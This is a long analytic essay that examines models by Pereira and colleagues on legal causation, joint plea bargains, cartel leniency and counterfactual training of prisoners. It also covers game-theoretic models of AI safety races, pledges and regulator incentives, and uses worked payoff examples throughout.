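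Pereira's group also relies on the legal philosopher Michael Moore, who wrote in 2009 that the law's own theory of causation is counterfactual dependence. Moore was describing that theory, which he himself criticises. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, he calls the but-for test by far the dominant explicit test, but lists many ways in which decided cases depart from it. For example, people are usually not liable for failing to prevent a harm, even if stepping in would have prevented it. An act that made a harm less likely is not its legal cause either, even if the harm depended on it. Courts also hold people liable for some harms that would have happened anyway.

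### Two fires, each sufficient

Suppose that Ann and Ben each carelessly start a fire. The fires merge and burn down a house, though either fire alone would have been enough. If either person had not lit a fire, the house would still have burned, so neither is liable under the but-for test. According to Moore, however, courts always find liability when both people were at fault, and almost always when the other sufficient cause was a natural event.

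The program's test for intention has the same weakness. Pereira and Saptawijaya describe two allied countries that bomb civilians together to end a war. Either country's killings alone would terrorise the enemy enough to end it. If the program removes only one country's killings, the war still ends, so those killings appear to be a side effect. Pereira and Saptawijaya avoid this by treating the allies as a single agent and removing both sets of killings. That is reasonable for allies with a joint plan, but less so for Ann and Ben, who may never have met.

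The legal scholar Richard Wright developed the NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test, which counts each fire as a cause. Wright (2001) discusses it alongside the tests in the American Restatements, which are influential summaries of the law. Under NESS, an act is a cause if it was necessary to some set of actual conditions that were together sufficient for the harm. Ann's fire, the dry timber and the lack of rain were sufficient to burn the house, whatever Ben did. Without Ann's fire, the rest of that set would not have been sufficient, so her fire was a cause. The same reasoning applies to Ben's.

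NESS also works when no single act is necessary or sufficient. If three factories each discharge a tonne of waste into a river, and two tonnes are enough to kill the fish, each factory is a necessary member of a sufficient pair. Moore reports that courts impose liability in such cases too.

Logic programs suit this test because the conditions of a rule form a sufficient set. One could look for a rule whose conditions are all true and check whether the defendant's act is among them. But the programmer would have to write the rules with the test in mind. In the forest-fire program, Pereira and Saptawijaya gave the lightning rule the condition that there was no barbecue, as a convenient way to keep the two explanations apart. If there had been both lightning and a barbecue, only the barbecue rule could have applied because of that condition, and lightning could not have counted as a cause even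 under NESS.

### When one cause forestalls another

Suppose next that Ann puts a lethal dose of poison in a man's tea, and Ben shoots him dead before it takes effect. Courts hold Ben, but not Ann, liable for the death, though she may be guilty of attempted murder. Both again escape liability under the but-for test, since the man would have died anyway.

NESS gives the right answer only if the conditions are described carefully. In the poisoning case, drinking a lethal dose is sufficient for death only if the man lives long enough for the poison to work, which he did not. If that condition is left out, the test wrongly counts the poison as a cause. Fumerton and Kress (2001) criticise NESS but report that scholars regard it as an improvement on the classic account by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. Applying NESS to the poisoning requires already knowing how poison kills, so the test only organises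 existing causal knowledge.

Joseph Halpern and Pearl proposed a definition of causation in 2005 that handles such cases by holding some facts fixed. Roughly, an act caused a harm if, with certain other facts held fixed, the harm would not have occurred without the act. In the example, if we hold fixed that the poison never took effect, the man would have lived without the shot, so the shot caused his death. No similar choice makes the poison a cause, because the shot kills the man whether or not he was poisoned.

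In the case of the two fires, the 2005 definition lets one suppose, within limits, that Ben's fire was absent. Whether the house burns then depends on Ann's fire, so her fire is a cause, and by the same reasoning so is Ben's. In 2015 Halpern revised the definition so that one may hold features fixed only as they actually were. Neither fire is then a cause by itself, but the two together are a cause, and each is part of it. Removing both allies' killings at once follows the same idea. A court that adopted the revised definition would have to add that being part of a cause is enough for liability, because otherwise Ann and Ben would again not be liable.

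The definition's result still depends on what the model includes. If the model records only whether the man was poisoned, was shot and died, then the poison and the shot have the same role as the two fires, and Ann counts as a cause of his death. The modeller has to include whether the poison took effect. Programs that represent time may make such an omission easier to notice. Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia build their program on the event calculus, a formalism for recording when events happen and what they change. They add an explicit model of causality and test it on the trolley problem and the doctrine of double effect.

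### What a court could use

Such a program would show a court explicitly why a judgement follows from stated facts and rules. Joe's lawyer could see which rule makes Joe responsible and dispute it. Suppose the lawyer argues that even if the exit had been open, smoke would have killed Judy before she reached it. Adding a rule to that effect reverses the result of the but-for test. This shows that the case depends on the smoke, though someone still has to find out how thick it was.

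Assigning probabilities to uncertain facts doesn't remove this need. Saptawijaya and Pereira describe a jury that knows only that a man fell from a footbridge and died, and that the defendant was on the bridge. The program calculates the probability that the defendant pushed him intentionally, given whether the defendant was running in a hurry and whether the bridge was slippery. It treats a probability of 0.95 as proof beyond reasonable doubt. New evidence can change the verdict, as in a real trial. But courts generally decline to put a number on reasonable doubt, and the modeller has to supply the probabilities that link running and slipperiness to an intentional push. If those are guesses, a precise result could seem more reliable than it is.

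The court must also choose the causal test. If the landlord had locked the exit that Joe blocked, either obstacle alone would have trapped Judy. Neither man would count as a cause under the but-for test, but both would under NESS. A program could apply either test, but it could not determine which one the law ought to use.

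## Would joint plea bargains and counterfactual training of prisoners work as proposed?

In a plea bargain, a defendant admits guilt in return for a lighter charge or sentence. Pereira, Santos and Lopes propose giving two accomplices a better bargain if both confess, and training prisoners in counterfactual thinking. A joint bargain could work where suspects stay silent only because they fear confessing alone, but it would also reward matching false confessions. One experiment found that counterfactual thinking made prisoners feel guiltier, but did not test whether they reoffended less.

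### The offer as a stag hunt

According to Pereira and colleagues, the law does not currently reward a second confession more highly because it proves nothing beyond the first. They think it deserves more, since two confessions can confirm each other and reveal more about the crime. They also want to encourage offenders to admit guilt.

They compare the suspects' choice to the stag hunt, but do not say what sentences would produce it. To turn the payoffs of 4, 3 and 0 into sentences, let each unit of payoff take two years off a maximum of ten. Confessing then corresponds to hunting stag, and suspect A serves these years:

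| | B confesses | B stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| A confesses | 2 | 10 |
| A stays silent | 4 | 4 |

As with hunting stag, confessing is the better choice only if the other suspect is more than 75% likely to do the same.

This offer differs from a normal plea bargain in two ways. First, a suspect who confesses alone serves the full ten years, though prosecutors usually reward that person most. Second, a silent suspect serves four years whether or not the other suspect confesses that both are guilty. The second could happen in New York or Texas, where an accomplice's testimony can't support a conviction without other evidence. But the first would still require a prosecutor to refuse any discount to the only suspect who confessed.

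### When would a bonus change anything?

In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, each suspect already does better by confessing, whatever the other does. If the prosecutor cuts the sentence for a joint confession from 8 years to 5, both suspects still confess, so the prosecutor gains nothing by reducing each sentence by three years.

The bonus matters if something makes it costly to confess alone. Suppose that a silent accomplice's friends take revenge on an informer, which the informer considers as bad as 8 more years in prison, and that nobody takes revenge if both confess. Counting revenge in years, A faces the following:

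| | Ordinary deal | Ordinary deal plus bonus | Revenge, no bonus | Revenge plus bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both confess | 8 | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| Only A confesses | 2 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| Only B confesses | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Both stay silent | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| A should confess if B's chance of confessing exceeds | 0% | 0% | 67% | 44% |

Without the bonus, suspects who fear revenge do best if both stay silent. With it, they do best if both confess, and confessing is also the better choice when the other suspect is equally likely to confess or stay silent. The proposal makes sense in cases like this, and gangs may provide real examples. Witness protection could also work. If it reduced the harm from revenge to the equivalent of 3 years, the total harm to A from confessing alone would be equivalent to only 5 years, and both suspects would confess without a bonus.

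A prosecutor can also remove the risk of confessing alone by making an offer that takes effect only if both suspects accept, and by agreeing not to use either confession if either refuses. American prosecutors already make "package deals" that depend on every defendant pleading guilty. A federal appeals court allowed one in *United States v. Pollard* (1992), where the government had linked a spy's plea to his wife's. But these deals put pressure on defendants who care about each other. An innocent woman might plead guilty to save her husband from a long sentence. The Supreme Court of California told judges in *In re Ibarra* (1983) to look into such pressure before accepting a package deal.

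Bruce Kobayashi argued in 1992 that prosecutors may have good reason to give the biggest discount to the most culpable defendant, who often knows the most. An equal bonus would give a gang's leader no more reason to talk than its driver. Oren Bar-Gill and Omri Ben-Shahar pointed out in 2009 that a prosecutor with limited resources cannot take every defendant to trial. Defendants could exploit this by all refusing to plead guilty, but each does better by accepting a deal. In Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar's account, defendants' failure to cooperate with one another already produces many guilty pleas without a joint bonus.

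### Innocent suspects and matching stories

In the stag hunt, catching the stag benefits both hunters. But two confessions benefit the public only if they are true, and the payoff table does not distinguish true confessions from false ones.

Melissa Russano and colleagues tested the effect of a deal in 2005 by accusing students of cheating on a problem they were supposed to solve alone. Some had actually helped another student, who was secretly working for the researchers. The following shares signed a confession:

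| Interrogation | Guilty | Innocent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special tactic | 46% | 6% | 7.7 |
| Offer of a deal | 72% | 14% | 5.1 |
| Deal, and playing down the offence | 87% | 43% | 2.0 |

The deal produced more true confessions but also made each confession weaker evidence of guilt. In a 2013 experiment by Lucian Dervan and Vanessa Edkins, more than half of the innocent students accused of cheating falsely confessed in return for a lighter penalty. These students risked much less than a prison sentence, so the percentages may not carry over to real suspects.

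A second confession would make up for some of this weakness if the suspects decided independently. With the figures for a deal, two guilty suspects would then be about 26 times (5.1 squared) as likely as two innocent ones to both confess. But if the second suspect just repeats what the first said, the ratio remains 5.1. A bonus for matching confessions gives suspects a reason to copy each other, or to agree on a story that blames a third person.

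Confessions can also match because the police have told each suspect what the others said. In Norfolk, Virginia, four sailors confessed to taking part in a 1997 rape and murder. DNA from the scene matched none of them but matched a fifth man, who said he had acted alone. The governor pardoned the four sailors in 2017.

A prosecutor could keep the suspects apart and reward only new facts that the police can check, such as where a weapon is hidden. That would make two confessions more valuable as evidence. However, each suspect would be less sure what the other will do, and this uncertainty is what keeps stag hunters from cooperating. Letting them talk would help them coordinate, but their agreement would then be weaker evidence that they are telling the truth.

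### Cartel leniency rewards the first to confess

Competition authorities face a similar problem with cartels, groups of firms that secretly agree on prices. Their usual solution is nearly the opposite of a joint bonus. In the United States, only the first firm to report a cartel can get full leniency from the Justice Department. The European Commission also gives the first firm immunity from fines, and it reduces the fines of later ones that provide useful evidence. Each firm therefore has a reason to report before the others do.

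Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues (2008), in *Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust*, tested such rules on 390 people in Stockholm and Rome. Participants played firms in pairs and could form a cartel by discussing prices. Under three of the rules, an unreported cartel had a 10% chance of detection in each round, and if it was detected, each member paid a fine of 200 points. With leniency, someone who reported alone paid nothing, while the other paid 200. If both reported at the same time, each paid 100. In terms of that round's fines alone, reporting was therefore better whatever the other did, as in a prisoner's dilemma. In a fourth version, a lone reporter also received the other's fine as a reward.

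| | Cartels legal | Fines only | Leniency | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs without a cartel that formed one, per round | 72% | 32% | 18% | 22% |
| Cartels reported, per round | not possible | 9% | 51% | 94% |
| Pairs in a cartel, on average | 96% | 58% | 26% | 23% |

Leniency more than halved the share of pairs in a cartel, compared with fines alone. Average prices were also lower than with fines alone, but no lower than when cartels were legal, because the surviving cartels were more stable. Only the reward brought prices down to the competitive level.

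*Trust, Leniency and Deterrence* (Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues, 2014) reports later experiments and concludes that leniency deters cartels mainly through distrust, because members fear that a partner will report them. A joint bonus depends on trust instead, since it benefits only suspects who trust each other to confess. The experiments did not test a rule under which two reporters do better than one, so they show only that distrust can produce confessions without a joint bonus.

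Other experiments qualify these results. Hinloopen and Soetevent (2008) also found fewer cartels under leniency, but in their experiment the surviving cartels were less stable. Brisset and Peterlé (2025), in *Impact of Leniency Programs and Follow-on Damages on Cartel Deterrence*, report that experiments do not clearly show that leniency works when participants can communicate freely. This matters for accomplices, who have usually had plenty of time to talk before their arrest. Informers may also face consequences that immunity doesn't cover. Bodnar, Fremerey and colleagues found that allowing victims to sue for damages reduced the number of cartels but made the remaining ones more stable. This drawback disappeared when the whistleblower was protected from damages, so removing a penalty for reporting alone helped, as it did with witness protection.

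Field evidence is also mixed, since researchers can only count the cartels that authorities discover. Bigoni and colleagues cite one study that found the American leniency reform of 1993 significantly increased deterrence, and another that found no significant increase after the European Union introduced its programme in 1996.

They also warn that large reductions for every member of a cartel could bring in many confessions but encourage people to form cartels. Joint plea bargains carry the same risk. The offer is a stag hunt only if two accomplices serve less time when both confess than when both stay silent. In the example with revenge, they served 5 years instead of 6. Criminals who expect this deal have less to fear from arrest. A joint bonus may still be worthwhile if the confessions expose other offenders or help victims recover their losses, but the number of confessions would be a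 poor measure of its success.

### Does counterfactual thinking make prisoners feel guilty?

Pereira and colleagues expect counterfactual training to sharpen prisoners' moral sense, speed up their parole and improve their later behaviour. They appeal to psychological research on prisoners and to their own model in which guilt spreads and improves cooperation. But in the later version of that model, the programmer decides which guilty agents reform, so we can't use the model to predict whether a guilty prisoner will reform.

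The psychological evidence comes from an experiment in *“What I did” versus “what I might have done”* (Mandel and Dhami, 2005). Ninety men in a medium-security British prison filled in a questionnaire in their cells. Half of the versions asked them to complete counterfactual sentences, such as "I probably wouldn't have been caught if only I had…", and the other half used factual ones, such as "I probably was caught because I had…". Some versions asked about the prisoner's character instead of his behaviour. Each man answered about being caught, convicted and sentenced, and rated his feelings on 11-point scales.

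Self-blame averaged 9.37 among the men who thought counterfactually and 7.14 among the others. The first group also felt guiltier, but not reliably more ashamed. The difference in guilt disappeared when Mandel and Dhami controlled for self-blame, which fits their view that thinking "if only I had" increases guilt by increasing self-blame. They assigned the questions at random, so the results are good evidence that the wording affected what prisoners reported just afterwards.

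However, the questions were about guilt "for being caught", convicted or sentenced, rather than guilt for the crime. One prisoner answered, "if only I had run faster". A man who thinks this way may blame himself severely without regretting what he did to his victim, and may only plan a better escape next time. Pereira and colleagues mention the Mafia when they point out that counterfactual thinking can also serve bad ends. Mandel and Dhami suggest asking prisoners what they could have done differently to prevent the crime, which would suit a training programme better.

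People may not think about their own decisions unless someone prompts them. Stefania Pighin, Ruth Byrne and Katya Tentori had people play a stag hunt, a prisoner's dilemma and a third game. Their abstract in *New paper on counterfactual thoughts about cooperation in social dilemmas* reports that players imagined things would have turned out differently if the other player had chosen differently. A prisoner who thinks "if only my partner had kept quiet" is thinking counterfactually but is unlikely to feel guilty as a result.

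### From guilt to reoffending

Mandel and Dhami did not follow the prisoners after release. June Tangney, Jeffrey Stuewig and Andres Martinez followed another group of inmates, as described in PsyPost's *After committing a crime, guilt and shame predict re-offense*, and found that those more prone to guilt were less likely to reoffend in their first year out. This makes the training more promising, but proneness to guilt is a lasting trait, and a few minutes of stronger guilt may not change it. People who have the trait may also differ in other ways that keep them out of trouble.

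Pereira and colleagues claim that, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Transforming Rehabilitation* (2013), strategies involving counterfactual reasoning strongly reduce reoffending. That source is a review of existing research. The ministry's description of it lists drug and alcohol treatment, behaviour programmes, mentoring and restorative justice, and the description by Iriss, in *Transforming rehabilitation*, adds accommodation, education and mental health services. Neither description mentions counterfactual reasoning, so the review appears to offer at most indirect support for the claim.

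Pereira and colleagues single out mentoring, and say that offenders who come to want a different life are the least likely to relapse. But wanting a different future differs from working out what one should have done in the past. The evidence for mentoring is also fairly weak. In London, the Ministry of Justice compared 39 offenders who had peer mentors with a much larger group of similar offenders. The Cabinet Office's *Justice Data Lab Analysis* reports no statistically significant difference in reoffending after a year, though a group of 39 is too small to reveal a modest benefit. Such evaluations do use the word "counterfactual", but for the comparison group, which shows what would probably have happened without the programme, as the Ministry of Justice's *Justice Data Lab* explains.

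The best support for counterfactual training comes from cognitive behavioural programmes, which try to change the habits of thought that lead to offending. Russell Webster, who writes about criminal justice, reports that a more recent ministry review found good evidence for these programmes and for restorative justice, but only mixed or promising evidence for mentoring. Cognitive behavioural programmes often ask offenders to review a past decision and consider alternatives, so counterfactual thinking may contribute to their success. They also teach self-control and problem-solving, so a study of a whole programme can't show which part worked.

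Linking the training to earlier parole would also give prisoners a reason to express guilt whether or not they felt it. Doing so would require no sacrifice, like the apologies that fail in the group's own models. Innocent prisoners would do worst, because they could show the expected remorse only by lying.

A proper test would assign prisoners at random to counterfactual training or to another activity of the same length, keep parole decisions separate, and count new convictions after release. If half of the prisoners would otherwise reoffend and the training reduced this to 45%, researchers would need about 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

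## What do the models say about regulating AI developers?

An AI company that skips safety work may reach the market first, which gives its rivals a reason to skip it too. Han, Pereira, Santos and Lenaerts modelled this race and concluded that safety rules help when the risk of disaster is in a middle range but can do harm when it is low. The limits of that range depend on numbers nobody has measured, and the conclusion is based only on developers' gains and losses. In later models that add regulators and users, even heavy fines fail unless regulators have a reason to enforce the rules.

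### A race between two teams

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race between two teams that must complete W steps to reach a goal, such as dominance in some field of AI. In each round, a team either follows safety precautions or ignores them. The precautions reduce a team's payoff by c per round and limit it to one step per round. A team that ignores them takes s steps per round, where s is greater than 1, so it finishes in W/s rounds if it is always unsafe. The first team to finish wins a prize B, and teams that finish together share it. The teams also divide a smaller benefit b in each round, in proportion to their speed. A team that is unsafe throughout loses everything with probability p, because of an accident or some other setback.

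In a short race the prize is so large that b and c hardly matter. The following table gives a team's average payoff per round for s = 1.5, in units of B/W:

| Disaster probability p | Both safe | Safe, rival unsafe | Unsafe, rival safe | Both unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.50 | 0 | 1.20 | 0.60 |
| 60% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 75% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| 90% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.08 |

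Two safe teams earn 1/2 each. Two unsafe teams share the prize sooner, so each earns s/2 per round if it avoids disaster, or (1 − p)s/2 on average. The teams are therefore better off if both are safe when

1/2 > (1 − p)s/2, or p > 1 − 1/s

An unsafe team takes the whole prize from a safe one and earns (1 − p)s on average. Safety is risk-dominant if it earns more in total against one rival of each kind:

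1/2 + 0 > (1 − p)s + (1 − p)s/2, or p > 1 − 1/(3s)

For s = 1.5, these limits are 33% and 78%. Han and colleagues call the range between them the dilemma zone, where the teams would do better if all were safe but imitation leads them to be unsafe. Above 78%, imitation favours safety without any regulation. Below 33%, imitation also leads the teams to be unsafe, but they earn more when all are unsafe.

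The dilemma zone contains two different games. At 60%, a team does better by being unsafe whatever its rival does, as in a prisoner's dilemma. At 75%, a team does best to be safe if its rival is safe, as in a stag hunt, but being unsafe is risk-dominant. The first game gives way to the second at 1 − 1/(2s), or 67%. Above that point, a trustworthy assurance that its rival will be safe would be enough to make a team choose safety, while below it the payoffs have to change.

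More teams make it more likely that an unsafe team wins. With five teams, the upper limit of the zone rises to 94%, while the lower limit stays at 33%. Tit-for-tat does not shrink the zone in a short race, because an unsafe rival is already ahead by the time a team responds.

### Why a rule can do harm

When the probability of disaster is 20%, two unsafe teams earn 0.60 each and two safe teams earn 0.50 each. A rule that forced both teams to be safe would therefore reduce each team's payoff by a sixth. The group calls this over-regulation, and it is the basis for the warning against imposing safety rules blindly.

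The result depends on measuring payoffs per round. If each team counted the whole prize regardless of how long it took to win, two unsafe teams would average (1 − p)B/2 and two safe teams B/2. Safety would then be collectively better at any risk above zero, and the dilemma zone would extend from 0% to 67% for every value of s. Measuring per round makes sense if teams go straight on to another race, as they do with successive versions of a product. It suits a single race for lasting supremacy less well. Behaviour also spreads in the model only when teams copy the winner in later races, and a single race would have none.

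The harm also depends on whose payoffs count, since "social welfare" in the model means the developers' average payoff. Han and colleagues tested a version in which a disaster also hurts the safe rival. In short races this changed almost nothing, because a team that has lost the prize has little payoff left for a disaster to reduce. Neither version includes harm to anyone outside the race.

If a disaster destroyed the prize and also caused public losses worth nine times as much, the lower limit would fall from 33% to about 3%. The upper limit would stay at 78%, since developers do not bear the public's losses. Most of what counts as over-regulation in the model would then be justified. The public could also benefit from having a useful technology sooner, which would raise the lower limit again, but the model leaves out that benefit too.

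### Long races

When the goal is very distant, earnings along the way matter more than the prize, and a lead in speed is worth much less. What matters most is the cost of safety and the chance that someone discovers unsafe conduct, in which case the team earns nothing in that round. With b = 4, c = 1 and s = 1.5, the conditions that Han and colleagues derive give these limits for p:

| Chance of discovery per round | Safety collectively better above | Always-safe teams risk-dominant above | Tit-for-tat teams risk-dominant above |
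|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 64% | 25% |
| 50% | 33% | 0% | 17% |

If unsafe teams have a 50% chance of being caught, always-safe teams prevail even when p is below 33% and all the teams would earn more by taking the risk. The group concludes that regulators should encourage risk-taking in such cases, for example by monitoring less.

This advice depends on safety being very expensive. Without monitoring, the limit in the second column is 2c/b, the cost of safety as a share of what each team earns from the market. In the example, that share is one half. If safety took only a tenth of earnings, two safe teams would do better than two unsafe ones whenever p was above 10%.

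### Sanctions and rewards

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models a short race in which teams can influence each other's speed. A sanctioning team always acts safely and slows down a rival that has acted unsafely, but also slows itself. It might report the rival to the authorities or refuse to work with it. A rewarding team speeds up a safe rival, perhaps by sharing knowledge or staff, and also loses some speed.

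Sanctions can work even if they slow the sanctioning team as much as the offender. With s = 1.5, cutting both teams' speeds by 0.75 lowers the upper limit of the dilemma zone from 78% to 67%. Cutting both by 1.5 removes the zone, because neither team then reaches the goal, so an unsafe team gains nothing by racing a sanctioning one. This differs from the prisoner's dilemma, where punishment needs to hurt the offender much more than the punisher.

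Very efficient sanctions cause over-regulation. Suppose a sanctioning team slows itself from 1 to 0.7 in order to slow its unsafe rival from 1.5 to 0.5. The sanctioning team then wins the race, so sanctioning is risk-dominant over unsafe development even when there is no risk of disaster.

Rewarding is risk-dominant over unsafe development if

p > 1 − (1 + speed added to the rival − speed given up)/(3s)

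A reward that adds 3 to the rival's speed and costs the giver 1.5 lowers the limit from 78% to 44%. But safe teams that accept rewards without giving any do better than those that give them, so rewarding teams remain rare. Unsafe teams can then replace the safe teams that give no rewards. In a population with both sanctioning and rewarding teams, the outcome is much the same as with sanctions alone.

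Han and colleagues recommend rewards when nobody knows how risky a technology is, because rewards did not make safe behaviour spread where the risk was low. They reserve strong sanctions for technologies known to be dangerous, such as new aircraft and medical products. The case for rewards is weakened by the fact that they avoid over-regulation largely by having little effect at low risk. An efficient reward also changes which outcome is best. With the reward just described, two rewarding teams would earn 1.25 each, more than the 0.75 that two unsafe teams earn even when there is no risk.

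### Safety pledges

A regulator who doesn't know the risk could also let developers choose whether to accept a rule. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, apply their earlier idea of prior agreements to the race. Before it starts, two teams can pledge to be safe, and the pledge binds them only if both make it. The model has five strategies:

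- Pledge, keep the pledge and sanction a rival that breaks it.
- Pledge and keep the pledge, but never sanction.
- Pledge and then develop unsafely.
- Refuse to pledge and develop unsafely.
- Refuse to pledge but develop safely anyway.

Teams that follow either of the first two strategies develop unsafely if their rival refuses to pledge.

In the simulations, openly unsafe teams prevailed when the risk was low. Pledging and sanctioning prevailed in the lower part of the dilemma zone, and safe teams that made no pledge prevailed at higher risks. Han and colleagues conclude that pledges give the desirable result in every kind of short race, and that no one needs to estimate the risk first.

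The payoffs explain why. When a team that pledges meets an openly unsafe one, both are unsafe and earn (1 − p)s/2 each, exactly what two openly unsafe teams earn. Ignoring any cost of making the pledge, pledging is therefore risk-dominant if

1/2 + (1 − p)s/2 > (1 − p)s/2 + (1 − p)s/2

This simplifies to p > 1 − 1/s, the same condition under which safety is collectively better. Openly unsafe teams lose their advantage because teams that pledge also act unsafely when competing against them. The sanction doesn't affect this comparison.

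Sanctions matter against teams that pledge falsely. If a sanction reduces both teams' speeds by 1, the sanctioning team stops moving, while the sanctioned team continues at 0.5 and still wins the prize. False pledging is then risk-dominant over sanctioning whenever p is below 60%. In the simulations, teams that pledged falsely survived when sanctions were this inefficient. The results were similar when an institution such as the European Union, rather than a competing team, imposed the sanctions.

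The pledge protects only the interests of the developers who make it, so it doesn't help if a disaster also harms the public. In the example where public losses are nine times the prize, safety is collectively better when the risk of disaster is above 3%, but pledging still prevails only above 33%. Between those risk levels, developers would openly refuse to pledge, which qualifies as success in the model. Unanimous pledges would also be harder to get from more companies, as with other group agreements.

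### Unequal competitors

Companies differ in how many rivals they face and how closely others watch them. To model these differences, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2022) placed the teams on networks in *Artificial intelligence development races in heterogeneous settings*. Using a square grid changed the results little. On networks with a few highly connected hubs, unsafe development in the dilemma zone was much less common in short races. In long races, regulators had less need to encourage risk-taking, though unsafe development sometimes spread even where safety was collectively better.

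The researchers then made the best-connected teams always develop safely. In short races, a small number of such teams greatly reduced unsafe development in the dilemma zone but had less effect where the risk was low. In long races, making only the best-connected team out of a thousand always develop safely was usually enough to make the whole population do so, even when developers would have earned more by taking risks. Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest that regulators could focus on a few influential developers.

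Regulating hubs relies on other teams copying them because they earn more. Hubs earn more in the model because they take part in many races and their winnings are added up. When the researchers divided each team's payoff by its number of neighbours, the results were almost the same as without a network. In the experiments described earlier, people ignored what their neighbours earned. Companies may watch their rivals' profits more closely, but the advice to regulate hubs would need evidence of this.

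### Who makes the regulator enforce the rules?

In the models described so far, sanctions come from a rival or from an institution that always enforces the rules. In *Trust AI Regulation?*, Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024) treat regulators as a third population with interests of their own, alongside developers and users. Users decide whether to adopt an AI system, developers whether to make it safe, and regulators whether to enforce the rules. Within each population, members imitate those who are more successful.

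In the basic model, a regulator receives funding when users adopt AI, whether or not it enforces anything. Enforcement costs money, so lax regulators always do better than strict ones, and developers have no reason to build safe systems. Larger fines don't help, because nobody imposes them. Users adopt AI only if an unsafe system is still better for them than none.

One remedy is to reward regulators for catching unsafe developers. Suppose enforcing costs a regulator 0.5 and each catch brings a net reward of 1.5. If every user adopts AI, regulators gain from enforcing only while more than a third of developers are unsafe. Suppose also that safety costs developers 0.5 and the fine is 1.5. Developers then comply only if more than a third of regulators enforce. As developers become safe, regulators have fewer unsafe ones to catch, so they stop enforcing and unsafe development returns. Alalawi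 and colleagues found that this cycle could continue indefinitely.

In *Both Eyes Open* (2023), Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and Han examine the same weakness using a model in which AI companies buy the services of private regulators, who act as auditors. They warn against paying auditors only for catching violations, since companies can adjust their conduct to how diligent the auditor is. Suppose that diligence costs 0.5, each catch earns 2, and companies behave well under a diligent auditor and badly under a lax one. Then neither auditor catches any violations, so the diligent one loses 0.5 and the lax one loses nothing.

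Bova and colleagues recommend that governments pay every auditor except those that missed a violation they should have found. With a payment of 2, the diligent auditor in the example ends with 1.5. The lax one ends with 2, or with nothing if its failure comes to light. The diligent auditor therefore does better on average if more than a quarter of such failures come to light, perhaps through accidents, whistleblowers or a second audit.

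### Users who check

Alalawi and colleagues also let users adopt AI only when the regulator has a good reputation. A regulator that neglects enforcement then loses its funding. If enforcement costs 0.5 and adoption brings 4 in funding, the regulator does better by enforcing once more than an eighth of users are willing to adopt, even if no unsafe developers remain. In the simulations, adding this option for users led to effective regulation, safe AI and widespread adoption.

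But if enforcement costs 5, more than the funding it brings in, conditional trust isn't enough. When unsafe AI is still useful to people, conditional trust even reduces adoption, because users wait for an approval that regulators can't afford to give. The researchers recommend that governments help pay for the capacity to assess AI systems and publish information about which regulators are reliable.

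Users in this model know each regulator's reputation without any effort. In *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026), checking a developer lowers the user's payoff, and the same user and developer interact repeatedly. The paper defines trust as checking less often. One kind of user checks every time until the developer has been safe for several rounds in a row, and then checks only occasionally. Over 100 rounds with a safe developer, a user who checks the first three and a tenth of the rest makes about 13 checks instead of 100.

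When developers build safe AI, users who never check do best because they avoid the cost of checking, so they can spread. Developers can exploit these users' trust if the penalty for unsafe AI is lower than the cost of safety. Much the same problem arose in the earlier models, where unconditional cooperators replaced those who paid for an agreement. Bashir and colleagues found that safe AI came into wide use only when the penalty exceeded the extra cost of safety and checking cost little enough for users to do it at least occasionally. Otherwise, users either adopted unsafe systems or adopted none. The researchers also studied agents that learn by trial and error instead of imitation, and the results supported their conclusion about the cost of checking.

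Conditional trust looks less promising in experiments with language models. In *Do LLMs Trust AI Regulation?* (2025), Buscemi and colleagues had language models play developers, regulators and users in games of this kind. The language models trusted and cooperated less than the evolutionary model predicts. Rewarding regulators helped when users trusted fully, but conditional trust could reduce cooperation. The results also varied with the language model used, so they are weak evidence of how real users or regulators would behave.

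### A rule that is too weak

In the race models, a rule does harm when it is too strict for the risk. Benjamin Laufer, Jon Kleinberg and Hoda Heidari give a different warning in a 2026 article in *PNAS*. In their model, one company develops a general-purpose AI system, another adapts it for a particular use, and they share the revenue. Each invests in safety and performance, anticipating what the other will do. The model does not include imitation or evolution.

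A weak safety standard that applies only to the second company can make the final product less safe than no standard at all. Suppose that without a standard, the first company would bring the product's safety to 6 and the second would raise it to 10. If a law requires the second company to reach at least 8, the first can stop at 3, knowing that the second must make up the difference, and the product ends at 8.

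Laufer and colleagues find that a strong enough standard for both companies can improve safety and benefit them both. Each can then invest without worrying that the other will leave the work undone, as with an enforceable agreement in the evolutionary models.

The race models can't produce the backfiring effect because their teams are either safe or unsafe and no company adapts another's system. The *PNAS* model, in turn, has no race between rival developers. A regulator following the advice from one model could therefore still make the mistake described in the other. For example, it might impose a lenient rule on hospitals and banks to avoid slowing the developers who supply them.

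### Pledges and laws in 2026

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, used to promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that promise in February 2026. Semafor reported that month in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In a short race, a team that stays safe whatever its rivals do earns nothing against an unsafe one, so the model predicts that such promises won't last. Anyone who thinks that companies respond to competition would make the same prediction without the model.

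The new policy is conditional, like the pledging strategies in the model, but a team in the model acts safely if its rival makes the same pledge, while a company under the new policy restrains itself only when it is ahead. This gives its rivals no reason to restrain themselves, because the company would not do the same in return.

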